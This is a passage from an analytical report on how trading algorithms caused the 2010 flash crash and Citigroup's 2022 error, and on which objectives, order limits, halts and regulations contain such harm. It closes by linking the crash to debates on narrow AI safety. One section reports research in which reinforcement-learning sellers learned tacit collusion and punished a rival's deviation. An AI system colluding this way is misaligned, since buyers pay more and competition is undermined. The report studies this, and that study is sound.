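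Bellia and colleagues conclude that most of the crashes began with high-frequency trading by investment banks and their clients, and that market makers then made them worse. Slower traders bought the shares at the reduced prices. Kirilenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour on 6 May 2010. The two studies cover different markets, and the French study's high-frequency category is much wider. It includes banks that accounted for 61% of all trades, while Kirilenko's category consisted of 16 specialist accounts.

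The French regulator classified traders by how long their orders lasted and how many they cancelled, and an algorithm that works a client's order can resemble high-frequency trading on both measures. Bellia and colleagues acknowledge that the banks' trading could be called algorithmic rather than high-frequency. Execution algorithms may therefore have started some of the 148 crashes, but the study does not separate them from the banks' other programs.

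It also found that the early sellers were informed, meaning they seemed to know something about where the price was going. A fund that is hedging or a bank that has mistyped an order does not fit that description. On this evidence, sellers like the one in 2010 are probably a minority among those who start brief crashes, though the French data cover only large stocks in one year.

Investigations of individual events are also slow. Nasdaq Helsinki fined Citigroup in 2025, three years after the mistaken sale, so a disruption in 2025 or 2026 may not have an official account yet.

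### The cases side by side

The last row of the table is the fund's earlier E-mini sale, which did not disrupt the market.

| Case | Objective | What went wrong | Size against normal volume | Price move | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | Keep clients' funds above a floor | Rule: sold more as prices fell | 67% of a day's volume, over several days | Down 32% | More than a year |
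| Sell program, 6 May 2010 | Hedge a fund's shares | Rule: followed volume and ignored price | 1.5% of a day's volume in shares and index futures | E-mini down 5.1% in five minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Fill 212 customer orders | Software: kept trading after orders were complete | Over half of trading in 37 stocks | More than 10% in those stocks | Exchanges cancelled trades in six stocks |
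| Volatility funds, 5 February 2018 | Deliver a promised multiple of each day's change | Rule: bought more as prices rose | About a quarter of the VIX futures market traded in one minute | VIX up from 17 to 37 | VIX still near 30 the next day |
| Citigroup, May 2018 | Move a client's shares between banks | Software and staff: only the purchase reached the auction | About 85% of a day's volume | Closing price rose | Next morning |
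| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Hedge a client trade | Input: value typed as number of units | Each order above 95% of a day's volume, under 1% of the total sold | European index down 4%, Sweden down 8% | About seven minutes in Nordic markets |
| Same fund's earlier E-mini sale | Sell at least 75,000 contracts | Nothing | Similar number of contracts, over more than five hours | No crash | None needed |

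## Would a better objective have prevented the harm?

The fund's instructions set a share of volume but not a price or time, so a critic can blame the objective. A fund that hedges wants protection at a reasonable cost, and an algorithm that pursued this goal would have sold more slowly. On this view, the action channel deserves little of the blame. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, where they write that the crash would very likely not have happened without so simple an algorithm. The objection can be tested by writing down the better objective and working out how an algorithm pursuing it would have sold.

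### Impact cost and timing risk

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) gives the best-known version of an objective that weighs the impact of selling quickly against the risk of waiting, as implementation-shortfall programs do. For a fund that is hedging, the risk lies in the shares it has not yet hedged.

Suppose the fund sells X contracts at a constant rate over T minutes, or X ÷ T a minute, and each extra contract a minute lowers the price it receives by η dollars. Every contract then sells for η × X ÷ T less than it otherwise would. Over X contracts this comes to

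impact cost = η × X² ÷ T

The model also includes a lasting effect on the price and a fixed cost per contract, such as half the spread. For a steady sale in small pieces, neither depends on the sale's duration T, so they do not affect the choice of speed.

A price change in the first minute affects almost the whole order, and one in the last minute affects almost none of it. Adding up the effects of these random changes gives

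timing risk = σ × X × √(T ÷ 3)

where σ is the typical size (standard deviation) of the change in a contract's price over one minute.

Selling 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes instead of five hours, a fifteenth of the time, multiplies the impact cost by 15 and divides the timing risk by the square root of 15, about 3.9.

These rough dollar figures assume that the 20-minute sale had an impact cost of 98.6 million dollars, Yueshen's lower estimate of what the fund lost. The risk figures assume a sale worth 4.1 billion dollars, a trading day of six and a half hours, and the daily volatility of 1.07% that Kyle and Obizhaeva use. The last column assumes three times that volatility.

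| Time to sell 75,000 contracts | Contracts a minute | Impact cost | Timing risk | Timing risk, volatile day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3,750 | $98.6m | $5.7m | $17m |
| 1 hour | 1,250 | $32.9m | $9.9m | $30m |
| 2 hours | 625 | $16.4m | $14.0m | $42m |
| 5 hours | 250 | $6.6m | $22.2m | $67m |

By these figures, selling over five hours would have saved the fund 92 million dollars and added 16.5 million of risk, or about 50 million given that day's volatility. Few sellers would pay 92 million to avoid that risk, so the objection looks right about the fund's own interest.

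These figures probably overstate the benefit of selling slowly, because much of the fund's loss came from the breakdown of arbitrage, which fast selling does not cause on an ordinary day. Almgren and Chriss themselves call the linear link between selling pace and price effect doubtful. If the price effect grew only with the square root of the pace, the 20-minute sale would cost 3.9 times as much as the five-hour one instead of 15 times. The slow sale would still save about $73 million.

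Past crashes also suggest that the pace of selling matters. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula underestimates the price fall for sales that last minutes but overestimates it for 1929, when lenders and brokers tried to spread the selling over several weeks. But many investors in 1929 had also kept money ready to buy after a fall they expected.

### When a cost-minimising seller still hurries

Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises the expected cost plus λ times the variance (the timing risk squared), where λ measures how much the seller dislikes risk. If λ is zero, the best schedule sells equal amounts at regular intervals. For any higher value, it sells fastest at the start and then slows down. A small departure from the even schedule removes much of the risk for very little extra cost, so they conclude that a seller should nearly always sell a little faster at the start.

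How much to hurry depends on what they call the half-life of the trade:

half-life = √(η ÷ λ) ÷ σ

The half-life is the time in which a seller with no deadline would sell about 63% of the order, not half. The paper's example of selling a million shares uses a λ of one millionth per dollar. With that λ and the dollar figures above, the half-life of the fund's sale is 20 minutes, and the fund would have sold about 47,000 contracts in that time. So a textbook objective could have produced a sale about as fast as the real one.

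That λ would be absurd for an order of this size. It implies that the fund would pay up to 490 million dollars to remove the 22 million dollars of risk in a five-hour sale. A half-life of five hours would require a λ 225 times smaller. But someone has to choose λ, and nothing in the formula indicates when a value that suits a small order is being used for a large one. With the same λ, an order for 750 contracts and one for 75,000 have the same half-life. Almgren and Chriss concede that this is counterintuitive and suggest raising η for large orders.

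The half-life shortens as volatility (σ) rises, so this objective calls for faster selling in a turbulent market unless η has risen enough to offset it. By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen 55% and the VIX had risen 22.5%. If η doubles when depth halves, the lost depth makes the half-life about 1.5 times as long and the extra volatility shortens it by a factor of about 1.2, so the algorithm should sell only about a fifth more slowly than on a normal day. By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's depth was left. On the same assumption, that would have made the half-life at least ten times as long, and volatility would have had to rise at least tenfold to cancel the effect. An algorithm that measured depth as it went would have nearly stopped selling, while one that took η from past trading and σ from the live market would have sold faster.

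The basic model does neither, because it fixes the whole schedule in advance. If price changes are independent, the seller learns nothing useful during the sale, and recalculating the best schedule halfway through gives the same answer. Almgren and Chriss point out that any such schedule is vulnerable to unexpected events and advise traders to watch the market and react quickly. As a rough substitute, they suggest setting σ artificially high from the beginning. In their formula this speeds up the sale, which would have been the wrong change on 6 May.

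### Losses that the seller does not bear

Menkveld and Yueshen estimated the fund's own loss from its trades. That loss shows that the 9% rule failed the fund, and sellers have a strong incentive to correct that kind of failure themselves.

Even an ideal objective for the fund counts only the price the fund receives, not other people's losses. If the whole market falls 1% while the fund sells, the fund gets at most 41 million dollars less for its contracts. The owners of US shares, then worth about 15 trillion dollars, lose 150 billion on paper, more than 3,600 times as much. On 6 May most of these paper losses disappeared within minutes, so people who had to sell during the fall bore most of the lasting damage.

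Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, model one group of forced sellers, funds that borrow to buy shares. Lenders limit a fund's leverage, the ratio of its holdings to its own money. For example, a fund with a leverage limit of 5 might hold $100 million of shares, with $20 million of its own money. If shares fall 2%, it has $98 million of shares and $18 million of its own money, a ratio of 5.4. To get back to 5, it has to cut its holdings to $90 million, so it sells $8 million of shares into the falling market. Its sales cause losses at every other fund with the same shares, and some of those funds then have to sell too.

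In the simulations of Paulin and colleagues, each asset has its own order book, so prices can collapse when buyers withdraw. Systemic risk depended strongly on how algorithmic traders behaved, how funds managed their leverage, and which funds held which assets. More overlap between portfolios usually makes contagion worse, but in some of their settings it made the system more stable. A seller that wanted to include harm to others in its objective therefore could not work out that harm from its own order alone.

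Even an objective that represented the fund's own interest perfectly could make it sell too fast. For a constant-rate sale, the time that minimises cost plus λ times variance is proportional to the square root of η. If other people lost three dollars for each dollar of the fund's impact cost, the best sale for everyone together would be the one the fund would choose if η were four times as high. That sale would take twice as long, so the fund would be selling at twice the best pace.

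### Simulated sellers in simulated markets

In an artificial market, researchers can change the seller and keep everything else the same. Gao and colleagues simulated the E-mini order book in steps of a tenth of a second, with five types of trader following fixed rules. Fundamental traders buy when the price is below an estimate of the contract's value. Two types follow recent trends, one over shorter periods and the other over longer ones, and noise traders trade at random. Market makers post bids and offers until their holdings reach a limit, then sell what they hold and stop trading for a while.

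Gao and colleagues fitted the simulated traders' behaviour to trading on the morning of 6 May. At 2:30 p.m. in the simulated day, they added a seller that followed the real seller's 9% rule. In the run they describe in detail, the price fell 2.6% in 11 minutes while market makers bought what the seller sold. Then many market makers reached their limits and began to sell too, and the price dropped another 4.2% in less than two minutes, to 1,053.5, compared with the real low of 1,056.

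The simulation matches the real crash partly because Gao and colleagues tuned the seller, the market makers' limits and the speed of the fundamental traders until it did. They also simulated an order for 120,000 contracts instead of the actual 75,000. In their later experiments, which are more informative, they changed one setting at a time, ran the simulated market many times and recorded the median fall.

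| Setting | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Seller's participation rate | The fall grew until the rate reached about 5%, then hardly changed |
| Market makers' holding limit | The fall grew up to a limit of about 8,000 contracts, then shrank |
| How often fundamental traders act | The more often they acted, the smaller the fall |

Once the price has fallen far enough, fundamental traders buy everything the seller has, so selling faster doesn't lower the price further. In this market, a fund that cut its selling rate from 9% to 5% would have gained very little, and only a much lower rate would have limited the fall.

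The last row of the table counts most against the objection. Fundamental traders normally acted at most once every ten seconds, while market makers could act every tenth of a second. When both could act equally often, the crash shrank to a small shock, even though the seller had the same order and followed the same price-ignoring rule. The harm came from the combination of that rule and the buyers' speed.

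No experiment gave the seller a price limit or let it slow down when market depth fell, so the study does not test the obvious fixes to the 2010 instructions. The simulated seller also used only market orders, while about half of the real seller's orders were limit orders.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, includes two simulated sell programs run without an attacker. One sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes and lowers the price 2.6%. The other sells 220,000 over five minutes, and the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes. The programs differ in both size and speed, but speed is what matters here, because the simulated value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price falls below fundamental value. They absorb the first program's 200 shares a second at a discount of $2.50 and the second's 733 a second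 at a discount of $9.17. For a share worth about $100, these discounts closely match the two falls.

The pace of selling determines how far the price falls in this market because the researchers assumed a link between the two, like Almgren and Chriss's. By the same arithmetic, the larger order would lower the price by less than 1% if the seller spread it over an hour. This result is consistent with the case for a better objective but is not independent evidence for it.

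In *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and Roventini, 2014), simulated flash crashes arise because high-frequency traders leave wide spreads and crowd onto the selling side, even without a large seller. The simulation in *Liquidity Withdrawal and the 'Flash Crash' on May 6, 2010* starts from the regulators' five preliminary hypotheses and also produces prices that reasonably resemble the real ones. Because such different models can all reproduce the crash, a resemblance to the real price path cannot establish what caused it.

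### Algorithms that learn how to sell

A fixed rule can be unsuited to the day's market conditions, so researchers have also trained execution algorithms by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many ways of selling and shifts toward those that cost less. It is hard to tell from the published work whether such programs slow down when depth falls. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) describes a study by Andrea Macrì and Fabrizio Lillo in which a program adapted to changes in price impact that it could not observe directly. It also describes a 2025 study that trained a program in a simulated order book where the program's own trades affected liquidity and later orders.

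A program like these can learn to sell less when selling becomes expensive. But it learns from the conditions in its training, and minutes in which 99% of the buy orders disappear are rare in any record. None of this work shows how such a program would behave in a real crash.

A separate worry is that programs with harmless goals might learn to collude. Suppose two funds must sell the same amount of the same asset over the same period. Their combined trading costs are lowest if both sell at an even pace. But each fund can gain by selling more at the start, before the other's sales lower the price, and if both do this, both have higher costs. The usual benchmark for competition is the Nash equilibrium, the pair of schedules where neither fund can gain by changing only its own.

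Lillo and Macrì, in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), trained two independent programs to play such a game. The programs' costs ended below the Nash benchmark, and their schedules were often closer to the cooperative one. Koulouris and Campajola, in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), found that this happened more often when the programs could use the history of prices during the sale.

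Their later paper, published in October 2026, investigates the mechanism. Each program had 100 units to sell in ten steps, and its reward depended only on its own proceeds. Its inputs were the price, the time, its own holdings, and the history of prices and its own trades, but nothing about the other seller. The researchers trained ten pairs over 40,000 sales each. All ten pairs sold more slowly at first than the Nash schedule and paid less than the Nash cost, but more than two sellers trading at a perfectly even rate would have paid.

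The researchers then trained a new program against a fixed copy of the learned schedule, and it found a way to sell that beat the schedule. They forced one program in each original pair to copy the new program's first trade. The other program sold more over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first still had units to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, the first program lost more from this than it had gained. On average, the response cost the other program nothing compared with keeping to its schedule, but nearby schedules would have earned it more and hurt the first program less. Koulouris and Campajola call this response punishment and take it as evidence of collusion.

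The evidence comes only from simulation, and the effects are very small. The extra sales are at most about a tenth of a unit at any step, out of 100 units. The researchers also set random price movements almost to zero, so a program could detect even a tiny change in the other's trading. In a real market, ordinary price noise would hide such a change. They leave stronger noise and more sellers for later work.

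Still, the learned response resembles the feedback of 2010. The programs receive prices but not each other's orders, so they might not be able to tell a fall caused by a rival's early selling from one caused by somebody else. If so, a program that has learned to sell faster after a rival's early selling would also sell faster in a general decline. Koulouris and Campajola did not test this.

None of these studies reports a program that learned to mislead other traders. Programs in Koulouris and Campajola's game could buy as well as sell, which would let a manipulator move the price back and forth, but those that punished a deviation only sold. Almgren and Chriss's theory is consistent with this, since its best selling schedule includes no purchases unless the price has a trend or its changes are correlated. But the programs in the game chose only how much to trade at each step and could not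 place and cancel deceptive orders, so the game cannot show whether they would learn to spoof.

### Many sellers at once

The fund could probably have avoided most of its own loss by including market impact in the objective, choosing a sensible value for λ and measuring depth live. A slower program would also have left more time for buyers to arrive, though the simulations give different estimates of how much slower it would have needed to be. The objection is sound to that extent, and both the objective and the action channel contributed to the harm.

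It is weaker when several sellers trade together. Lillo and Macrì cite evidence from a large set of real orders that the cost of a sale depends strongly on whether others are selling the same asset. Suppose four funds sell equal orders at the same time and each plans only for its own order. The price responds to all four, so each fund's impact cost is four times what it planned for. If they could agree on a pace, each would take twice as long, by the same square-root rule that applies to outsiders' losses. The slow selling that the learning programs settled on resembles a weak form of such an agreement, and competition authorities have reason to object to it because buyers pay more.

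Rules that follow volume are even more sensitive to the number of sellers using them. In the simple model of the volume loop, one seller at 9% raised volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to about 36,000 when each contract sold led to five contracts of trading. Two such sellers would raise it to 200,000. With three, volume would grow until one of the orders ran out. Each fund could defend its 9% as modest, and a better objective would not help it find out how many others had chosen the same rate.

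## Which order limits and trading halts contain such harm?

A seller cannot see how many others have chosen the same pace, but the firm handling its order and the exchange receiving it can limit what the order does, whatever its objective. The firm can block an order because of its size, or suspend or cancel it while it trades. The exchange can pause trading in one contract, one share or the whole market. Citigroup's mistaken basket of May 2022 hit many of these limits, and UK regulators recorded in their notices what each one did.

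### Caps on the size of an order

Besides hard blocks, Citigroup's London order system had soft blocks, which were warnings that the trader could override. The table gives the levels that the FCA lists. The last column applies them to the 2010 sell program of 75,000 futures worth 4.1 billion dollars, though a futures desk would probably have had different limits.

| Limit | Level in London on 2 May 2022 | The 2010 order |
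|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket, hard | None (New York had $4bn) | Just above New York's cap |
| Value of one stock's order, hard | $2bn | Above |
| Quantity in one order, hard | 200 million shares | Far below |
| Share of average daily volume, hard | None for orders sent to an algorithm (95% for others) | Far below |
| Value of the whole basket, soft | $100m | Above |
| Value of one stock's order, soft | $50m | Above |
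| Share of average daily volume, soft | 30% | Far below |

The two hard blocks in force stopped 58 of the 349 stock orders. The cap on a single order was too high to stop more of them, at 12,000 times the roughly 166,000 dollars of each stock that the trader had meant to sell on average. A cap on the whole basket would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since May 2013, but the firm never added it to the London version of the same software.

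Citigroup cut the cap on a single order to 250 million dollars three days after the incident. On 13 May it added a basket cap of 4 billion dollars and extended the 95% cap on daily volume to orders sent to algorithms.

A cap on order size also limits how fast a VWAP algorithm trades, because the algorithm spreads the order over the day. The algorithm received mistaken orders worth 189 billion dollars and sold 1.4 billion dollars of them in 14 minutes. At the same proportional rate, it would have sold about 30 million dollars of a 4 billion dollar basket in that time, or somewhat more, because trading suspensions reduced the actual sales.

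A cap on order size does much less to restrain an algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume. At 9% of volume, an order for 10,000 contracts sells as fast as an order for 75,000 but finishes sooner. If a cap had halved the 2010 order, the program would still have had 37,500 contracts to sell, more than the 35,000 it had sold when the price reached its low.

A cap on an order's share of daily volume would not have affected the 2010 order, because its 75,000 contracts were only a few percent of normal E-mini trading, which Aldrich and colleagues put at several million contracts a day. If Kyle and Obizhaeva are right that a given share of volume moves the price more in a busier market, a uniform cap would be loosest in the largest markets, where a fall spreads furthest.

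### 711 warnings in one window

The basket set off 711 warnings, which the order system listed in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, mixed in with the soft ones. The trader could select "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and chose to override.

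The soft limit on the basket's total value should have given the clearest warning. But the missing price feed that had hidden the mistake on the main screen also affected this check. It produced only a message at the bottom of the list that the system could not find the total. A final confirmation box then showed the true value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

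Traders were used to this window. In November 2020 another trade on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed the window, which the trader said appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks.

A soft block can catch a mistake if the trader reads it. It would have done little in 2010, when the seller intended to sell 75,000 contracts and would presumably have confirmed the order. A hard block would have forced the seller to find someone with the authority to raise the limit, or to split the order into smaller ones. That might have led to a conversation about how fast to sell, but a block on order size does not itself limit the speed of selling.

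### Limits on an order that is already trading

A firm can stop an order during trading if the price moves too far. Citigroup's algorithmic system suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident. During the incident, the system suspended eight orders worth 2.4 billion dollars at the 15% limit. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have stopped more orders, which is plausible since the whole Swedish market fell about 8%. The firm restored the 5% limit four days after the incident.

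Other controls caused most of the suspensions. The system suspended 242 orders, and the PRA counts 234 alerts for orders that broke limits on the rate of messages. These limits restrict how often an algorithm sends instructions, regardless of price or value. They happened to catch these orders because the orders were so large that the algorithm had to send a great many instructions.

Among firm-level controls, a price limit fits the 2010 case best because the program was instructed to sell without regard to price. The E-mini was down about 3% for the day when the sale began and about 9% at its low. A limit 5% below the starting price would have stopped the program only in the last minute before the exchange's pause, after it had sold most of its 35,000 contracts. A 2% limit would have stopped it at about 2:41 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, with roughly 15,000 contracts sold.

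But on turbulent days, a 2% limit would often stop harmless orders, and a fund that is hedging would lose its protection just when prices were falling. Citigroup's staff loosened their limit in 2020 in response to similar conditions.

People can also step in, but on 2 May 2022 the monitoring failed at every stage. In six seconds the system generated 284 alerts, one for each order above 25 million dollars. The desk that normally watched for these alerts was on leave. The desk covering for it usually monitored clients' orders and did not act on the alerts. While the market fell, the covering desk's staff called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause.

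A separate team, responsible for spotting disorderly markets, used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team raised the matter by email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. He then needed several attempts to cancel the basket. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time. A test that followed an order through all of them could have exposed the gaps between them.

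### The five-second pause in the futures market

CME's Stop Logic works on a single contract, regardless of who is selling or why. Before waiting stop orders trade, the exchange's matching system checks how far they would move the price. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the E-mini's limit was six index points in either direction, just over half a percent at the time.

Suppose the last trade was at 1,056 and a fall of one step would set off stop orders to sell 1,500 contracts. If bids for only 1,000 contracts are waiting between there and 1,050, the sales would push the price out of the permitted range, so the system stops trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt. Trading restarts with an auction like the opening auction, which sets a single price from the waiting orders.

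The safeguard therefore depends on how far the next orders would move the price, not on how far it has already fallen. The E-mini fell nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause without triggering it.

The main evidence that the pause ended the 2010 fall is its timing, since the price steadied as soon as trading resumed. During the pause, buyers could add orders to the nearly empty order book without sellers using them up.

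The five-second pause cannot have worked by holding back the sell program, which at its average pace of 2,700 contracts a minute would have sold only about 225 in that time. The program also based its target on the previous minute's trading volume, so five seconds without trades hardly lowered it. A halt of more than a minute would have left the program no volume to follow until other people traded again.

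Aldrich and colleagues leave open another explanation. Soon after the pause, the reporting system began to mark delayed reports of SPY trades as late, and traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The pause may also have been necessary for that correction but not enough on its own to end the crash.

Prices can also rebound without a halt, as Technip's shares partly did in 2013, and the E-mini might have recovered without one once its price had fallen far enough. The pause probably helped, because the E-mini began to recover within seconds of the restart, but one event is not enough to show how much. It did not protect the share market, where some prices kept falling for minutes.

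### Price bands and market-wide halts

After the crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, known as limit up–limit down. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies, and wider for very cheap shares and for many shares near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

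With these bands, nobody could have sold Accenture shares for a cent in 2010, and Procter & Gamble could not have lost a third of its price in a few minutes without a pause. Bands of this width would probably have paused trading in many Swedish shares in 2022. But a band moves with the price, so it does not prevent a slow slide. Nvidia closed 13.8% lower on 20 November 2026, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), and a share can fall that far over a day without leaving its band.

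Market-wide halts, often called circuit breakers, stop trading in all shares when an index falls a set amount below its previous close. In the US, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading in index futures also stops during these halts.

The 2010 rules required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. did not trigger a halt. The Dow fell a little over 9%, so the rules would not have halted trading at any time of day. Today's rule would have, because the S&P 500 was down 8.58% at its low. The index was down only 4.35% at 2:40, so the halt would have come in the last minute or two of the fall, too late to prevent most of it but in time to prevent many of the extreme trades in individual shares.

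The 4% fall in Europe's main index during Citigroup's sale would not have reached that threshold. EU law requires exchanges to be able to pause trading after a large price move, but it does not set a common index threshold.

The S&P 500 first triggered the US rule at its present levels in March 2020, when trading halted four times. On 9, 12 and 16 March the halt came within six minutes of the opening, and the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On 18 March it came just before 1 p.m., and the index closed down 5.2%. Prices kept falling after the first three halts because investors were responding to real news about the pandemic. Brazil's exchange halted trading six times in ten days that month, according to Exame's *Circuit breaker* (2026).

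US share prices have since fallen sharply on some days without reaching the threshold. The S&P 500 lost 4.36% on 5 November 2026, its worst day since it fell nearly 6% in April 2025, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026).

South Korea's exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8% for a minute, and again at 15%. A 10-minute auction follows each halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The halt of 7 July 2026 was the sixth that year and only the twelfth in the exchange's history, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). Trading halted again on 28 and 29 July. The second of these halts was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Another halt came on 15 October.

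These falls had causes that a halt could not remove, including doubts about technology companies' spending on artificial intelligence and, in late July, tension in the Middle East. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, so it helps most when a temporary lack of buyers caused the fall, as in 2010.

### Halts that hasten selling or move it elsewhere

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes how traders who fear being unable to trade could send aggressive orders as the price nears the limit, accepting prices they would otherwise refuse. These orders increase both volume and price swings. An algorithm that sells a fixed share of market volume would then sell faster too.

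The evidence is mixed. One study finds that China's daily price limits on individual shares calm trading, but it describes the earlier evidence as contested and cites a study that found a magnet effect on the Tehran exchange.

China's market-wide halts had worse results. In January 2016 the country introduced a 15-minute halt when a leading index fell 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. On both 4 and 7 January the index hit the first threshold, then reached the second within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days, saying it had produced a magnet effect. Because the two thresholds were so close together, closer than those in the US, anyone who had not sold by the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

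Evidence from the 1987 crash is also discouraging. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 review, reports that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts and some of the largest total losses. But countries differed in many other ways, and a halt might not stop a decline that lasts several days.

Halts can also send selling elsewhere if they cover only part of a linked market. On 6 May 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders for them went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. On 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower, the price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses in about 470 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs cannot easily hedge a fund when some of the shares it holds are not trading, and many funds fell much further than their holdings.

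The same gap can open between countries. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) points out that US-listed funds that hold Korean shares can trade while trading in Seoul is halted, so their prices may drift from the value of those shares.

South Korea also has a narrower control, the sidecar, which suspends program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in index futures while other share trading continues. It did not prevent the wider halts of July 2026. On 7 July it took effect at 10:23 a.m., and the exchange halted the whole market at 1:51 p.m. The exchange also used it on 28 July, shortly before a full halt, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

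A sidecar, which blocks program sales of shares, would not have affected the 2010 sell program because that program was trading futures. It would, however, have stopped arbitrageurs from selling shares against the futures they bought. That could have protected shares for a while, but the futures market would have lost an important group of buyers.

On 4 March 2026, Thailand's exchange halted trading in shares, index futures, index options and futures on individual shares when its index fell 8.01%. It also asked members not to use program trading for the rest of the day after shares reopened, according to MGR Online (2026).

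### The duty to avoid disorderly markets

Laws against manipulation depend on what a trader intended, but rules on algorithmic trading apply to a firm's systems. In the UK, the PRA requires firms to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and stop their systems from working in a way that "may create or contribute to a disorderly market", and the FCA has a rule in almost the same words. To enforce these rules, neither regulator has to prove that a firm moved prices or intended to.

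Nobody accused the trader in the Citigroup case of manipulation, but the FCA fined the firm 27.8 million pounds and the PRA fined it 33.9 million, after discounts for settling. The FCA (2024) said the firm's failings had "risked creating a disorderly market". The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

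The UK rules come from the EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, which remains in force in the EU. MiFID II sets separate duties to prevent incorrect orders and to prevent market abuse, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* explains. A more detailed regulation, 2017/589, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders, and alerts within five seconds of a problem.

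These rules apply to execution algorithms, which decide when to sell and how much. The law covers any program that decides some aspect of an order beyond where to send it, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains.

US rules are less direct. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers with access to share markets to have automatic controls that reject erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. It first enforced this rule against Knight Capital. In futures, the CFTC withdrew a proposal to regulate algorithmic trading firms directly and in 2020 adopted principles that instead require exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading.

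The US law that bans spoofing also bans trading with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution, but only in the closing period. CME's rules prohibit reckless disregard for orderly trading at any time. A seller can break that rule without intending to move the price. But recklessness is harder to prove than a missing control, and a fund that chose a standard algorithm from a broker's menu could argue that it had no reason to expect a crash.

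Recent reviews suggest that basic caps are now common but testing is weaker. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Some firms' simulations did not cover a wide range of market conditions. Others had not clearly recorded who was responsible for each control, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA required two firms to confirm formally that they would make improvements.

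In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors because they had been applying the rules differently from one another. It covers order controls, testing, outside suppliers and, briefly, artificial intelligence. The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

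The UK review did not cover the brokers that run execution algorithms for clients, so its findings don't show whether a broker's controls today would stop a large order to sell at 9% of trading volume with no price limit. The order would not count as erroneous, because the client meant to place it. A regulator could still object under the broader duty to avoid contributing to a disorderly market, but the Citigroup case, which began with a typing mistake, did not test how far that duty reaches.

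## What does the crash show about the safety of narrow AI systems?

The flash crash tests a common view among people who write about AI safety, that a system is unlikely to do much harm if it does one job, has no harmful goal, or is only a tool in someone's hands. The sell program was about as limited as an automated system can be, and it did what its instructions required.

### The argument from tools and narrowness

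In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The institute was a research group that hoped to make very advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool displays the answer for a person to use or ignore, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, his example of a tool, scores possible routes and shows the best one. He believed that tools are safer than agents, even agents with carefully designed goals, and that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did.

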